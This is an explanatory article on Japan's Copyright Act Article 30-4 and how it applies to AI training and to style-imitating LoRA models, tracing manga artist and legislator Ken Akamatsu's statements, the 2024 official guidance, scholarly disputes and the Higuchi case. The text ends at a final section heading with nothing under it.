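# Ken Akamatsu on Article 30-4 and the limits of AI training on copyrighted works in Japan

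## What does Article 30-4 allow, and where has Akamatsu explained it?

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act is an exception to copyright that lets anyone use a protected work without the owner's permission, on two conditions. The use must have no "enjoyment purpose", meaning that its aim is something other than reading, viewing or listening to the work, and it must not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The article expressly covers the analysis of works by computer, and people who train artificial intelligence (AI) models in Japan on other people's text and pictures rely on it. Lawyers and artists have argued over both conditions since about 2023, by which time programs that generate pictures from short written requests were widely used.

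Ken Akamatsu is a manga artist who has sat in the House of Councillors, the upper house of Japan's parliament, since 2022. He has spoken about Article 30-4 from both sides of that argument. His known remarks are few, and the English versions vary in quality.

### The words of the article

The opening words of Article 30-4 permit a person to exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary", in the English translation quoted in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* (Ueno, 2024). Tatsuhiro Ueno, a professor at Waseda University, sat on the subcommittee that wrote the General Understanding, the government's non-binding guidance of March 2024 on AI and copyright. He has promoted the exception since 2016.

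The phrase "in any way" in Article 30-4 covers more than copying. A practising lawyer's slides, *AIと著作権をめぐる議論の現在* (The Current Debate on AI and Copyright) (Yamazaki, 2024), set out the acts involved in building a model. Whoever assembles the training data copies the works in it. If that person supplies the data to a separate developer, they transfer the works or transmit them over a network, and copyright law treats each of these as a separate act. Another business may later carry out additional training, copying further works to adapt the finished model to a special use. Article 30-4 can cover all of these steps. The phrase "to the extent considered necessary" limits each step to what its purpose requires, so someone who needs drawings for analysis gains no right to post them for visitors to browse.

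The central condition is that the person's purpose must not be to enjoy "the thoughts or sentiments expressed" in the work, or to have "another person" enjoy them. The Japanese term for enjoyment, *kyōju*, means taking something in and benefiting from it, so a reader who finds a comic dull still enjoys it in the legal sense. Someone who runs a program to measure the thickness of the lines in ten thousand comics does not enjoy them in this sense. The words "another person" cover cases such as the operator of a comics website, who may never open the comics but puts them there for others to read.

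The article then lists three examples of permitted use: testing in the development of certain technology, data analysis, and computer processing in which no human perceives the work. The second example, which is the one that matters for AI, covers extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing the language, sounds, images or other elements of "a large number of works" or a large volume of other data. Writers in English use "data analysis", "information analysis" and "text and data mining" interchangeably for this. A use that matches none of the examples can still qualify if it has no enjoyment purpose. Japanese lawyers disagree about whether a use that matches the second example qualifies automatically, even if the trainer also wants the model to reproduce parts of the works.

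The article's last sentence is the proviso, which withdraws the permission if the act "would unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". That judgement depends on the kind of work, its purpose and how the person uses it. The exception never covers a use with an enjoyment purpose, whereas the proviso removes uses that the exception would otherwise cover. A person can therefore analyse works without intending anyone to read them and still lose the exception. "Unreasonably" implies that owners must accept some harm, but the article gives no examples of how much. A user who loses the exception can still use the work lawfully with the owner's permission or under another exception in the Act.

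### Why training needs an exception at all

Unlike a student looking at drawings, a computer has to store a work in order to process it. Ueno explains that Japanese law treats this storage as reproduction to the extent that it amounts to physical replication. Article 21 reserves reproduction to the copyright owner, even if the copy stays inside one company. Without an exception, a developer would need permission for every protected item in the training data.

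Requiring permission could put an end to AI training on material gathered from the web. In a paper in *AI・機械学習と個人の権利* (AI, Machine Learning and the Rights of Individuals), Kurita, a law professor at Nagoya University, explains that a developer would have to decide whether each item is a protected work, identify its owner and then obtain consent. Kurita warns that this could impose prohibitive costs on development, but also describes the owner's power to refuse a use and bargain over its price as an important means of securing creators' economic independence.

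High cost to developers would not on its own justify taking that power away. The Agency for Cultural Affairs, the government body in charge of the Copyright Act, gave a further reason in an October 2019 paper on the amended exceptions. Copyright owners earn money from people who pay to read, watch or hear a work. Someone who only analyses the work doesn't reduce that audience, so the owner ordinarily loses nothing that copyright exists to protect.

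This reasoning is strongest when the analysis produces something unlike the works analyzed, such as a plagiarism detector or a table of word frequencies. It is weaker for a program that learns from pictures to generate more pictures, because those may compete with the originals for the same audience. Much of the dispute over the proviso is about whether that kind of competition matters legally.

### From Article 47-7 to the 2018 amendment

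Japan's parliament, the Diet, adopted the first version of the exception in 2009 as Article 47-7, which Ueno identifies as the world's first exception for text and data mining. The United Kingdom followed in 2014, Germany in 2017, France in 2018, the European Union and Switzerland in 2019, and Singapore in 2021.

The old article covered little besides analysis by computer. Kakinuma (2023), in *生成AIと著作権* (Generative AI and Copyright), reprints its definition, which ended in "other statistical analysis". The current Japanese text, reproduced in Ueno's lecture slides, *生成ＡＩと情報解析規定* (Generative AI and the Information Analysis Provision) (Ueno, 2024), no longer includes the word for "statistical", but the English translation in Ueno's article still does. Readers of the English may therefore think a developer must show that training a model is a kind of statistical analysis, which the current Japanese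 wording does not require.

The 2018 amendment moved analysis into the new Article 30-4 and made it one example of a wider principle. Akiyama (2019), *平成30年改正の概要と立法過程* (Outline and Legislative Process of the 2018 Amendment), is a lecture by a former official of the Agency's copyright division who worked on the 2009 and 2018 changes. Akiyama lists flexible exceptions as the first of the amendment's four pillars, ahead of digital teaching materials and access for people with disabilities, and traces them to a working team set up about three years before the lecture to discuss "fair use", the open-ended exception in American law. The drafters wanted a rule that would not need rewriting for each new technology. The broad proviso was part of the same design, whereas Article 47-7 had excluded only databases made for use in such analysis.

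The lawmakers did not have today's image generators in mind. Yamazaki dates the arrival of Stable Diffusion and similar programs to 2022, and notes that most earlier AI supported decisions or made predictions, though a few projects did generate pictures. Machine learning itself did not take the lawmakers by surprise, however. Ueno was calling Japan a "machine-learning paradise" in print by 2017. Legal scholars had also considered imitation before the public had these tools. In 2020 the Kyoto University professor Yasuyuki Echi, in *AI生成物・機械学習と著作権法* (AI-Generated Works, Machine Learning and Copyright Law), examined whether the proviso applies when a developer feeds every Disney film into a computer to build a model that makes new films in the Disney manner. Kakinuma took up the same case in 2023.

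The exception the Diet enacted is unusually broad by international standards. Ueno points out that anyone may analyze works for commercial or other purposes, that copyright owners cannot opt out, and that the article does not require the analyst to have lawful access to the works. Ueno also cautions that the exception covers only training and does not permit anyone to infringe copyright with the model's output, a limit that gets lost when people repeat the "paradise" slogan.

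### Akamatsu's position in the debate

Akamatsu is known for the manga series *Love Hina* and *Negima!*, and won his seat in July 2022 as a candidate of the governing Liberal Democratic Party. A chronology from that campaign, Akamatsu (赤松健, 2022), lists his earlier copyright fights, including one over the danger that the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, would let prosecutors bring copyright cases without a complaint from the owner. Japan's large scene of fan-made comics depends on owners choosing not to complain. Akamatsu, a rights holder himself, campaigned to protect that scene from stricter enforcement before he took up AI.

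In his June 2023 talk in *US-Asia Comparative Copyright Law Roundtable*, Akamatsu (2023) said that he ran the copyright department of the Japan Cartoonists Association as an executive director. He was also deputy secretary-general of his party's project team on AI and a board member of the party's subcommittee on digital content. Both party bodies hold hearings with industry and have invited companies including OpenAI, Stability AI and Microsoft. He said that he also made a point of hearing from artists who reject AI.

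In November 2024 Akamatsu became parliamentary vice-minister, a junior ministerial post, at the education and culture ministry, which includes the Agency for Cultural Affairs. Since September 2026 he has held the same rank at the Digital Agency and the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office has a minister for intellectual property strategy, who presented the government's 2026 intellectual property plan in June, according to minutes from the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房). Akamatsu is therefore close to copyright policy again, although the appointment does not by itself make him responsible for it.

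### His statements and how well they survive

Two of Akamatsu's statements have circulated in English: the roundtable talk of 10 June 2023 and a later social media post about a model that imitated the manga artist Kishin Higuchi. He also has a blog and a YouTube channel and can speak in the Diet, so these two statements may not be everything he has said on the subject in Japanese.

The talk is the more important of the two because he discusses Article 30-4 by name in it. He reports a demand from artists that the Diet amend the proviso to show which training it forbids, and answers that its present meaning needs to be clarified first. He says it is hard to tell whether the proviso applies to models that store no images. He also gives the article as one reason an artist would struggle to win a lawsuit over a LoRA, a small add-on file that makes an image model draw in a chosen style. These passages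 concern the proviso or the article as a whole, and he does not explain the enjoyment purpose.

The English text includes a definition that mentions enjoyment, but it is in one of the translator's starred notes, and a reader could easily mistake it for Akamatsu's. The translation is on a wiki about generative AI, which atwiki's *生成AI問題に関する相談窓口* (Consultation Desks for Generative AI Problems) presents as a volunteer record of the problems and controversies the technology has caused. Some notes explain terms, and others dispute what Akamatsu says. In one, the translator objects that one of Akamatsu's claims about manga artists has no verified source, and in another, near the end, asserts that "they" will never allow artists to opt in or out. The account of how officials read the proviso is also the translator's, so it is not evidence of what Akamatsu thought.

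The translation has errors. Two paragraphs appear twice, and one sentence describes what "the report" highlights, as if the translator had begun summarising instead of translating. The most serious error is the statement, attributed to Akamatsu, that "images are not protected by copyright". This is false, and it contradicts his remark in the same talk that an artist could sue successfully if a model file contained the image itself. He was almost certainly talking about style, meaning an artist's general manner of drawing, which copyright does not protect. The translation is a fair guide to the order and general direction of his argument, but its exact wording is not very reliable.

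Akamatsu was describing the law before the official guidance on it existed. The government had adopted a programme calling for clearer views on the proviso only the day before, and the subcommittee that took up the task first met on 26 July.

The English versions of the post on the Higuchi LoRA disagree about the legal test and about who may be liable. Liu translated it for the games site Siliconera in *Manga Artist Ken Akamatsu Discusses Japanese Copyright Law and AI*, and Peters quoted another translation on ComicBook.com in *Japanese Politician Suggests AI Protection Is Coming for Manga Artists*. A third wording appears in *The Growing Concerns of Japanese Creatives Over AI-Generated Images*, an article from the aggregator Coinlive that is useful mainly as a check on the other two. In all three, the LoRA's distribution page claimed that its maker had used none of the artist's own work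 in training, and Akamatsu thinks this would not rule out infringement.

| English version | When the result infringes | Position of the LoRA's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | When it is "similar enough" to copyrighted material | In breach of copyright, like the user |
| Peters | When it meets "similarity and dependence" | May possibly become an infringer |
| Coinlive | When it meets "similarity and reliance" | Liability still under discussion |

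The second and third versions are more reliable. For infringement, Japanese law requires both that the new image share the earlier work's creative expression and that it derive from that work. Akamatsu, who deals with copyright for an artists' association, is unlikely to have left out either requirement. "Possibly" also fits because the answer depends on the facts of each case. The version in Peters also mistakenly says that the product "can be copyrighted" where the context calls for "can infringe".

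Neither Liu's page nor Peters's gives a date in its text. Coinlive's article refers to official guidelines released in March and to Fumio Kishida as prime minister, which suggests it was written in 2024, before Kishida left office that October. If so, Akamatsu made both statements before he joined the government, and neither is a ministry's view of the law. None of the three English versions of the post mentions Article 30-4. The post is about what a model produces, and the wiki's translation of the talk is the only English source for his reading of Article 30-4.

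## When does training on other people's works fall outside the exception?

Training on a large collection of works falls outside Article 30-4 if the trainer wants the finished model to output creative expression from those works, because the copying then has an enjoyment purpose. It also falls outside the article if the copying causes unreasonable harm under the proviso. The one example of such harm that lawyers broadly accept is unauthorized copying of a database sold for computer analysis. Most training on text and pictures from the open web involves neither that purpose nor such a database, so it stays within the exception.

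This reading comes from the General Understanding, a subcommittee document from March 2024, and it does not bind the courts. The document explains that copyright law governs relations between private parties, so judges have to interpret it case by case. The subcommittee published its views anyway because there were hardly any judgments on generative AI, and artists, developers and users were all worried about their legal position. It did not judge any existing AI system, and it said it would revisit the document as cases accumulated. Some footnotes record opinions that differ from the main text. A developer who follows the guidance can point to a considered official reading of the Act, but a court may still disagree.

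### One copy, two purposes

The statute lists data analysis as a use without enjoyment, and AI training ordinarily counts as data analysis. However, a person can make a single copy for several purposes, and in the subcommittee's view the exception does not apply if enjoyment is one of them, even a minor one.

In *機械学習への著作権法30条の4の適用について* (On Applying Article 30-4 to Machine Learning), Matsushita (2025) quotes an example that the Agency for Cultural Affairs gave in 2023. A company copies photographs of a place, extracts the shapes of the buildings and the ground, and makes a computer-generated film from them. Extracting the shapes is analysis, so Article 30-4 applies if only the shapes remain in the film. But if viewers can still perceive the expressive features of the original photographs, the company also copied the photographs to show them to people, and Article 30-4 does not apply.

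The equivalent for a generative model is training it with the intention that it output all or part of the creative expression in its training data. The subcommittee's example is deliberate overfitting, or training a model so closely on its data that it tends to reproduce it. The subcommittee had in mind additional training of an existing model, but Tamura (2025), in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* (Copyright Issues Surrounding Generative AI), notes that developers can get the same effect when they first build one. The added aim matters because, unlike mere analysis, a model built to output the owner's expression may take away part of the owner's paying audience.

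The enjoyment must be of the works the trainer copied. A developer does not lose the exception just because they hope people will enjoy the model's new pictures. Otherwise hardly any developer of an image generator could rely on Article 30-4, since people make pictures to look at them.

The trainer's purpose at the time of copying is what counts, and a court would not have to accept the trainer's own account of it. The subcommittee would also consider how the trainer used the works and what led up to that use. Later outputs can serve as evidence. A few images that resemble training works do not normally prove an enjoyment purpose, but if a model produces such images remarkably often, there is some reason to infer one. That inference fails if users caused the resemblance by deliberately asking for it. According to one opinion in the footnotes, effective technical measures against infringing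 output would count in the developer's favour.

This doctrine comes from the Agency and the subcommittee, not from Akamatsu's 2023 talk. In a note to the English version, the translator reports that officials had begun to treat training as possibly illegal where people could directly perceive a work's essential features, and presents this as a reading of the proviso. This may confuse readers, because in the official scheme that point falls under enjoyment purpose.

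### What the proviso covers

The official test for the proviso is whether the use conflicts with the market for the work or blocks a future way of selling it. Kakinuma reprints an exchange from the 2018 Diet debate in which a legislator asked whether someone could analyse a database that was on sale without buying it. Tsukasa Nakaoka, the Agency's deputy commissioner, replied that the courts would ultimately decide, but that such copying would conflict with the market for the database and so fall under the proviso.

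The subcommittee extended that case to include databases delivered online as well as those sold on disc, and it noted that copying part of a database can infringe if that part is itself creative. Suppose a newspaper shows its articles to readers on a website and also sells them to analysts through an API, which lets programs fetch the data in an orderly form. A developer who avoids the fee by copying the web pages may fall under the proviso if the copied material includes a creative part of the database. This point was also in some doubt, because a footnote records the opinion that an API does not always amount to a protected database.

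A technical block does not by itself take training outside the exception. The most common block is robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, which pages not to collect. The subcommittee held that an owner's objection alone does not trigger the proviso, because an exception exists to allow use without consent. Evading a block matters only if other facts, such as a record of licensing data, suggest that the owner will sell the site's contents as a database for analysis. In that case, a developer who evades the block and collects the contents in bulk damages future sales of the database. The subcommittee's examples of owners who both block crawlers and sell data were large foreign publishers, including the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*.

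Some disagreed even with this, arguing that evading a block would not necessarily harm future sales, or that the proviso should not apply even if it did. Another comment was that the harm is to the database, so the owners of the individual works in it could not rely on the proviso. An illustrator who blocks crawlers from a personal gallery but has no database to sell therefore gets little help from this part of the guidance.

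The subcommittee also discussed pirated copies in relation to the proviso, but it did not conclude that training on them triggers it. It reasoned that developers often cannot tell whether a file is infringing, since infringing files range from whole comics on pirate sites to social media posts that quote too much. It did say that developers should strictly refrain from collecting data from sites they know to be pirate sites. If the model later produces an infringing image, courts can treat a business as the infringer even when a user generated the image, and they are more likely to do so if the business knowingly used a pirate site.

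A footnote goes further, recording an opinion that the training itself is more likely to fall under the proviso if the developer knew, or should have known, that a copy was pirated. Tamura rejects that view by comparing Article 30-4 with Article 47-5, a companion exception that lets operators show small portions of works alongside search or analysis results. Article 47-5 expressly excludes people who show a work knowing its source is infringing, but Article 30-4 has no such wording. Tamura adds that a duty to avoid infringing copies would make large-scale collection difficult, and that analysis alone does the owner little economic harm. The comparison is a good reason not to read an automatic ban on pirate sources into the proviso. It is a weaker reason not to treat knowledge as one factor, because the proviso requires courts to consider how the person used the work.

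The hardest question is whether competition from new works that resemble the old ones only in style counts as unreasonable harm. The subcommittee accepted that AI output might replace demand for a particular creator's works. In its main text, it nevertheless said that this is not unreasonable harm if the output shares none of the creative expression in the training works. A "certain number" of opinions disagreed, on the ground that the owner's interests under the proviso can extend beyond the losses that infringement causes.

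### The scholars' dispute

Nine months before this guidance appeared, Akamatsu called deciding whether the proviso applies "a challenging problem that won't be easily resolved" (in the English version of his talk). His reason was that the models store no images. That does make it harder to show what a developer copied, but the official test for the proviso is about markets and does not depend on what the finished model contains.

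Matsushita, a lawyer at Nishimura & Asahi, reads both limits narrowly, which would remove most of the uncertainty. Matsushita argues that a person can enjoy a work only by perceiving it, and that nobody normally perceives the works during machine learning. Government papers from 2018 gave the same reason for including machine learning in the exception. The finished model consists of numbers in which no one can see a drawing. A picture appears only when someone later uses the model, which is a separate act, often by a different person.

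Matsushita also relies on the statute's list, which includes data analysis as an example of use without enjoyment. Matsushita argues that the example would have no function if a court that found data analysis still had to ask about enjoyment. The Diet had also resolved in 2018 that uses permitted under the old exception should remain permitted, and the old exception did not mention enjoyment. Matsushita describes a developer who trains translation software on well-written text to make it write well. On the official approach, that developer might have an enjoyment purpose too.

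An example from one of the officials who drafted the 2018 amendment raises a difficulty for the argument from perception. The official regarded a service that automatically scans books for its customers as use for enjoyment because the customers will read the files, even though no one sees the pages during the scanning. Matsushita would distinguish a model from a scan because someone must still use the model to make a picture. That distinction is convincing for a general-purpose model with millions of possible uses, but much less so for one that a developer builds to reproduce particular works.

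Tamura's objection to the argument from the list is again based on Article 47-5. That article already covers analysis with an enjoyment purpose, but on the stricter condition that the operator show only a minor part of each work. If Article 30-4 covered the same training without that condition, Article 47-5 would be redundant at the training stage. Matsushita replies that Article 47-5 covers only preparation for showing the results of an analysis, so the two articles can overlap without conflict. By Matsushita's own account, most scholars accept that an enjoyment purpose can exist alongside analysis.

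Tamura also accepts it, but would find such a purpose only where the developer did something that general-purpose training does not require. He doubts that frequent resemblance is a useful sign. The web has many pictures of Luffy, the hero of the manga *One Piece*, alongside his name. A model trained on the web may therefore draw a recognisable Luffy whenever a user types the name, although its developer never intended this. The same would happen with many other characters, and no one could say how frequent the resemblance must be to show such a purpose.

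Tamura would instead deal with such cases under the proviso, which would apply if the developer could have installed a safeguard against look-alike output at reasonable cost but did not. This protects owners more than Matsushita's reading, under which the proviso protects only markets for uses without enjoyment, such as the sale of databases for analysis. The weakness of Tamura's approach is that a court would have to decide which safeguards were available and affordable at the time.

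These theories differ mainly in when a developer becomes liable. Matsushita agrees that a developer who trains a model to reproduce works should sometimes be liable, but only once someone uses the model to infringe. On the majority view, a copyright owner could act against the training itself, before anyone generates an infringing picture.

### A model trained on every Disney film

The Disney hypothetical that Echi devised and Kakinuma took up shows where the approaches differ. If the developer wants the model to output recognisable scenes or characters from the films, then under the official approach the training has an enjoyment purpose and the exception does not apply. If the developer wants only the films' general style, the training has no enjoyment purpose, and whether the exception applies depends on whether the proviso protects Disney from the resulting competition.

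According to Matsushita, Echi in later work would apply the proviso to someone who targets one owner and uses all or much of that owner's work to make competing content in the same style. Matsushita objects that this would indirectly protect style, which copyright law leaves free for everyone. Tamura agrees and cites Kakinuma for the same conclusion. Tamura adds that creators need no wider rights as an incentive, since AI now lets many amateurs make good work, and that legislators find it hard to take rights back once granted.

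Of the three, Tamura gives Akamatsu's caution the most support, reading the proviso as reaching beyond databases and depending on technical facts that differ between developers. Kakinuma supports it less. The Diet record he reprints settles the question for databases and leaves other cases to the courts, but his conclusion on style would reduce the doubt. Matsushita's own reading weakens the case for caution because it makes the proviso fairly easy to apply. Yet Matsushita also reports that scholars disagree about almost everything beyond databases, which is good evidence that Akamatsu described the state of the law correctly.

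### What the courts have decided

Matsushita's 2025 survey of the dispute cites no Japanese judgment that applies Article 30-4 to AI training, and it is unclear whether any court had issued one by late 2026. The best-known Japanese lawsuits over AI and copyright are about AI search. In August 2025 the *Yomiuri Shimbun* sued the American company Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court, and the *Nikkei* and *Asahi Shimbun* sued it jointly later that month. Perplexity's service finds web pages relevant to a user's question and has a model write an answer from them. The newspapers accuse Perplexity of using their articles without permission.

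The court could decide the newspapers' claims in these cases by looking at how much of their wording appears in the answers, without ruling on how anyone trained the model. Under the General Understanding, Article 30-4 can cover the copying needed to build a search database if the operator does not aim to output the creative expression of the articles. An operator with that aim has to rely on Article 47-5, which allows only minor use that is incidental to the search or analysis.

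## Can an artist stop a model made to imitate their style?

An artist in Japan can probably stop such a model only if it reproduces creative expression, meaning the concrete, original features of particular drawings. Copyright does not protect style, so a model that captures only style is probably lawful to train and use. Style and expression are hard to separate in practice, because people often train these models on a handful of one artist's pictures, which may share creative expression as well as style.

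### How people make and share a LoRA

The usual tool for imitating one artist is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). General image models such as Stable Diffusion can draw in many styles, but CTPwiki's *LoRA* explains that they may fall short when a user wants something specific, such as a particular genre of manga. Retraining the whole model would be expensive, so the maker of a LoRA leaves the original "base model" unchanged and trains a small correction to it.

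An image model consists largely of tables of numbers (matrices). If W is one of these tables, the LoRA changes it to W + sBA, where B and A are much smaller tables and s sets the strength of the change. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it holds a million numbers, while a B of 1,000 by 8 and an A of 8 by 1,000 together hold only 16,000. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, has the model estimate that noise, and adjusts the numbers in B and A to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the modified model turns noise into new pictures that resemble the training set.

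Training a model to imitate an artist's style can take very few pictures. The volunteers at atwiki, who campaign against the practice, say it takes between a few and about 30, and that the finished file is around six megabytes. fal's *Krea 2 Style LoRAs*, a collection of 1,503 style files for one image model, used about five pictures for some files and about ten for others.

LoRA makers often choose a trigger word that calls up the style when a user types it. Users can also adjust the strength of the style or combine LoRAs of two artists. Many LoRAs circulate on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. According to atwiki, some have vague names that hide which artist they imitate, and many makers never upload their files, so an artist may not know that a LoRA of their work exists.

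### Style and expression in one drawing

Suppose a manga artist named Sudō has a style of thin, unbroken lines, pale flat colours and long-necked figures. One of her drawings shows a lighthouse keeper from above, on a spiral stair, with a cracked round lantern, a coat sewn from signal flags and a heron asleep on her shoulder. Someone who draws a bus driver in thin lines and pale colours copies only Sudō's style, but someone who redraws the keeper with the same lantern, coat and heron in the same arrangement copies her expression, even if they use thick black ink.

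The General Understanding classes style as an idea, and says ideas should stay free because owning them would restrict what other people can express, and because a culture gets more works if everyone can use the same ideas. A lighthouse keeper holding a lantern, for example, is an idea that anyone may draw. For similarity, the General Understanding adopts the test from a 2001 Supreme Court judgment, which is whether people can directly perceive the essential features of the earlier work's expression in the new one.

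The line between style and expression is less clear for a whole body of work. If the same face, lantern and coat appear in all of Sudō's drawings, an imitator could call them part of her style. The subcommittee anticipated this argument and said that a small set of one creator's works may share creative expression as well as a style, and that courts have to draw the line case by case. A footnote records the opinion that courts should consider how easy AI has made it to create works when they decide which features are essential, but it leaves open whether this should widen or narrow protection.

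### Does a LoRA contain the artist's pictures?

In his June 2023 talk, Akamatsu said he received dozens of direct messages a day, particularly from beginner and intermediate illustrators. One of their main complaints was that dubious businesses were making money from LoRAs. He thought these artists would struggle in court because a LoRA keeps an artist's style but not the pictures. In the English version, he says that a LoRA stores "a matrix that expresses noise removal methods", which is a fair description of the small tables B and A.

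The translation's mistaken statement that images are unprotected may be a transcription or translation error, because the Japanese words for style (画風, *gafū*) and image (画像, *gazō*) differ by a single character. Only the original Japanese of his talk could confirm this.

A LoRA contains no picture files, as Akamatsu said, but a model can still reproduce pictures it was trained on. In January 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that they could recover about a hundred near-copies of training pictures from Stable Diffusion. They concentrated on pictures that appeared many times in the training data.

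That is a tiny share of what Stable Diffusion trained on, but a LoRA may be more prone to memorisation. A base model of a few gigabytes trained on billions of pictures has room for only a few bytes per picture. A six-megabyte LoRA made from ten pictures has 600 kilobytes for each, enough to hold an ordinary compressed image. This does not show that any particular LoRA has memorised its training set, but the small size of the file is not evidence that it hasn't.

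The subcommittee thought that a trained model is usually not a copy of the works used in training. But if a model is very likely to generate images similar to those works, a court may find that their creative expression remains in the model and treat the model itself as a copy. The subcommittee expected this to happen more often when the trainer had an enjoyment purpose. The copyright owner could then ask the court to order the model's destruction, unless an exception covers that copy. An artist whose drawings keep reappearing in a LoRA's output may therefore have a better case than Akamatsu suggested.

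### Training aimed at one creator

Whether someone may copy an artist's pictures to make a LoRA depends first on what they want it to produce. Article 30-4 does not apply if the pictures share creative expression and the maker wants the LoRA to output it, because the copying then has an enjoyment purpose.

Many makers will say they wanted only a strong influence from the artist. The subcommittee would then ask whether they aimed to produce images in which people can directly perceive the originals' creative expression. How a maker prepared the training data may help answer this. The maker of *Artist Style LoRA*, a model on Hugging Face, deleted characters' names and some fixed features of their appearance from the training labels, saying the aim was to learn a style and not characters. This supports a claim that the maker had no enjoyment purpose, but it would be weak evidence if the model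 still produced the characters.

The proviso might also rule out such training, and Ueno describes training aimed at specific creators as one of its two contested applications. The subcommittee's main text does not count demand lost to style imitations as unreasonable harm, although some opinions it recorded did. The subcommittee also said that, outside copyright, someone who generates imitations in bulk might owe damages if they deliberately or negligently harm the artist's business or personal interests. The scope for such a claim is narrow. In a 2011 case about North Korean works outside Japanese copyright protection, the Supreme Court held that using such works is not normally a civil wrong unless it harms some other legally protected interest.

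People who train a LoRA only for their own use at home can rely on the separate exception for private copying, even if Article 30-4 does not cover the training. That exception does not let them share the collected pictures or post infringing output online. An artist's realistic targets are therefore people who publish LoRAs or the images made with them.

### The Higuchi case

Kishin Higuchi, who draws the manga *Ekijin no Karute*, found that someone had made a LoRA that imitated his drawing. According to Peters, the discovery left him depressed. He banned fan art of his series and asked established artists for advice, including George Morikawa, the creator of *Hajime no Ippo*. Liu reports that people had been scraping Higuchi's work to generate images for profit, but according to the LoRA's page on Civitai, all the training pictures were self-made. Neither article establishes which account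 is true.

Akamatsu replied in a social media post, probably in 2024, that even if the maker's statement was true, making and using the LoRA could still infringe copyright if the requirements of similarity and dependence were met.

Infringement requires dependence, meaning that the new picture derives from the earlier work. The subcommittee would find dependence if the user knew that work and had the model generate its creative expression. If the user did not know the work but the model had trained on it, a court would normally presume dependence. The user might rebut this by showing that technical safeguards, such as a filter, prevent the model from outputting expression from its training data. If the user did not know the work and the model had not trained on it, the subcommittee would treat the resemblance as a coincidence, and there would be no infringement.

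An artist can often prove dependence without seeing the training data. It may be enough to show that the user had an opportunity to see the work, or that the two pictures are very similar. The user can answer that the work was not in the data, and a court can order the developer to disclose what it used.

Higuchi could probably prove dependence without much difficulty. Someone who draws training pictures in his style must have seen his work, and anyone who chooses a LoRA because it imitates him very likely has too. The maker's statement also covers only part of the data, because a LoRA works only on top of a base model, and atwiki points out that the base model affects every image. If Higuchi's published pages were in the base model's training data, a court might presume dependence from that alone.

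Scholars have not settled how to apply this requirement to AI. In lecture slides from February 2024, Tamura asks whether the person operating the model or the AI must have had access to the earlier work. He notes that people can depend on a work without being aware of it, for example when they automatically copy a whole book without looking at one of its illustrations. In a paper on dependence, Echi attributes much of the debate to the difficulty of seeing how a model uses a work internally.

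Similarity would be harder for Higuchi to prove. He would have to identify a particular drawing and show that its creative expression appears in a particular output. Showing that people recognise his style would not be enough.

If the artist succeeded, the user who generated the image would be the first person liable. OpenAI takes a similar view of its own service. According to Nakano (2026), *AIによるイラスト／キャラクター生成の著作権法上の問題点* (Copyright Issues in Generating Illustrations and Characters with AI), this view became widely known in March 2025, when pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli were a popular topic. Akamatsu wrote that the LoRA's developer may be liable too. The guidance supports this where the model often produces infringing images, or where the developer knew it was likely to and did nothing to prevent it. A court can order even an innocent infringer to stop, but it can award damages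 only if the infringer acted intentionally or negligently.

Akamatsu also said the government was considering rights other than copyright, such as publicity rights, which let well-known people control the commercial use of their identity. In August 2026 the Ministry of Justice published guidelines on these rights and generative AI. They cover people's likenesses and voices, so they probably won't help much if an artist's complaint is about drawing style.

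For artists in Higuchi's position, Akamatsu linked to the Agency for Cultural Affairs and its legal advice form. Lawyers answer questions there for free, but few affected creators had used the service as of November 2024, according to atwiki.

### Three LoRAs based on one artist

Suppose first that someone collects twenty of Sudō's lighthouse drawings and trains a LoRA to reproduce the keeper with her lantern, coat and heron. The copying has an enjoyment purpose, so it infringes unless Sudō agreed or another exception applies. She could ask a court to stop it, to have her drawings removed from any data set likely to be used again, and perhaps to have the LoRA destroyed. An image of the keeper made with it would probably infringe as well, and a court would presume dependence because her drawings were in the training data. However, a court might see the recurring features as style rather than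 expression, and she might not be able to prove what the maker intended. On Matsushita's narrower reading of enjoyment, she might have to wait until someone generated an infringing image.

Suppose the maker wants only Sudō's lines and colours and chooses drawings of hers that share no characters or objects. Under the subcommittee's main view, Article 30-4 covers the training. It is less clear whether the proviso applies. Echi would apply it if the maker used all or much of her work to compete with her. A generated picture of a bus driver in her style does not infringe. If the model unexpectedly gives the driver the heron and the flag coat, that picture may infringe even though the training was lawful.

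In the last case, the maker trains the LoRA on a fan's imitations instead of Sudō's own drawings. If the imitations share only her style, the training copies nothing of hers, although the maker may need the fan's permission if no exception applies. If the fan redrew the keeper, the imitations contain Sudō's creative expression, so copying them to reproduce the keeper raises the same problem as copying her originals.

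The imitations might also come from an AI model. Automaton's *Shin Megami Tensei artist Kazuma Kaneko says teaching AI to draw like him was more time consuming than making art from scratch* describes how the developers of the game *Tsukuyomi* did this with Kaneko's cooperation. They apparently trained a model on dozens of his illustrations, generated hundreds of thousands of images, and trained it further on those he judged faithful to his style. Someone who did this without permission would still have copied the originals at the start, and training on imitations later would not undo that. Who owns such imitations is a separate question. Sekiguchi (2026), in *Japanese AI-image copyright fight could bring first court test of human creativity*, reports on a dispute in Tokyo and Osaka that may show how much human involvement an AI image needs for copyright protection.

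Dependence is the main uncertainty at the output stage for a LoRA trained on imitations. If the user knows Sudō's drawing, or if the base model was trained on it, Sudō can argue dependence in the usual way. If neither is true, the subcommittee's categories suggest that the resemblance is a coincidence. But it isn't a coincidence if the fan copied the keeper from Sudō and the LoRA learned her from the fan's drawings. The guidance does not address this indirect route, so a court would have to decide whether it establishes dependence.

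### Did Akamatsu change his mind?

Akamatsu's two statements are mostly about different stages. In 2023 he discussed training and the contents of the file, and in the later post he discussed the images people make with it. A LoRA can be lawful to train and still produce an infringing image, so he could hold both views without contradicting himself.

His earlier remark is too pessimistic if it refers to every lawsuit over a LoRA. Even in 2023, Article 30-4 did not protect infringing output, so an artist who found their own character in a generated image already had a possible claim. The remark is more accurate as a warning to artists who object only to the imitation of their style. The later post offers them nothing new, because it still describes similarity to an existing work as a requirement.

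## Why did Akamatsu put guidelines before a change in the law?

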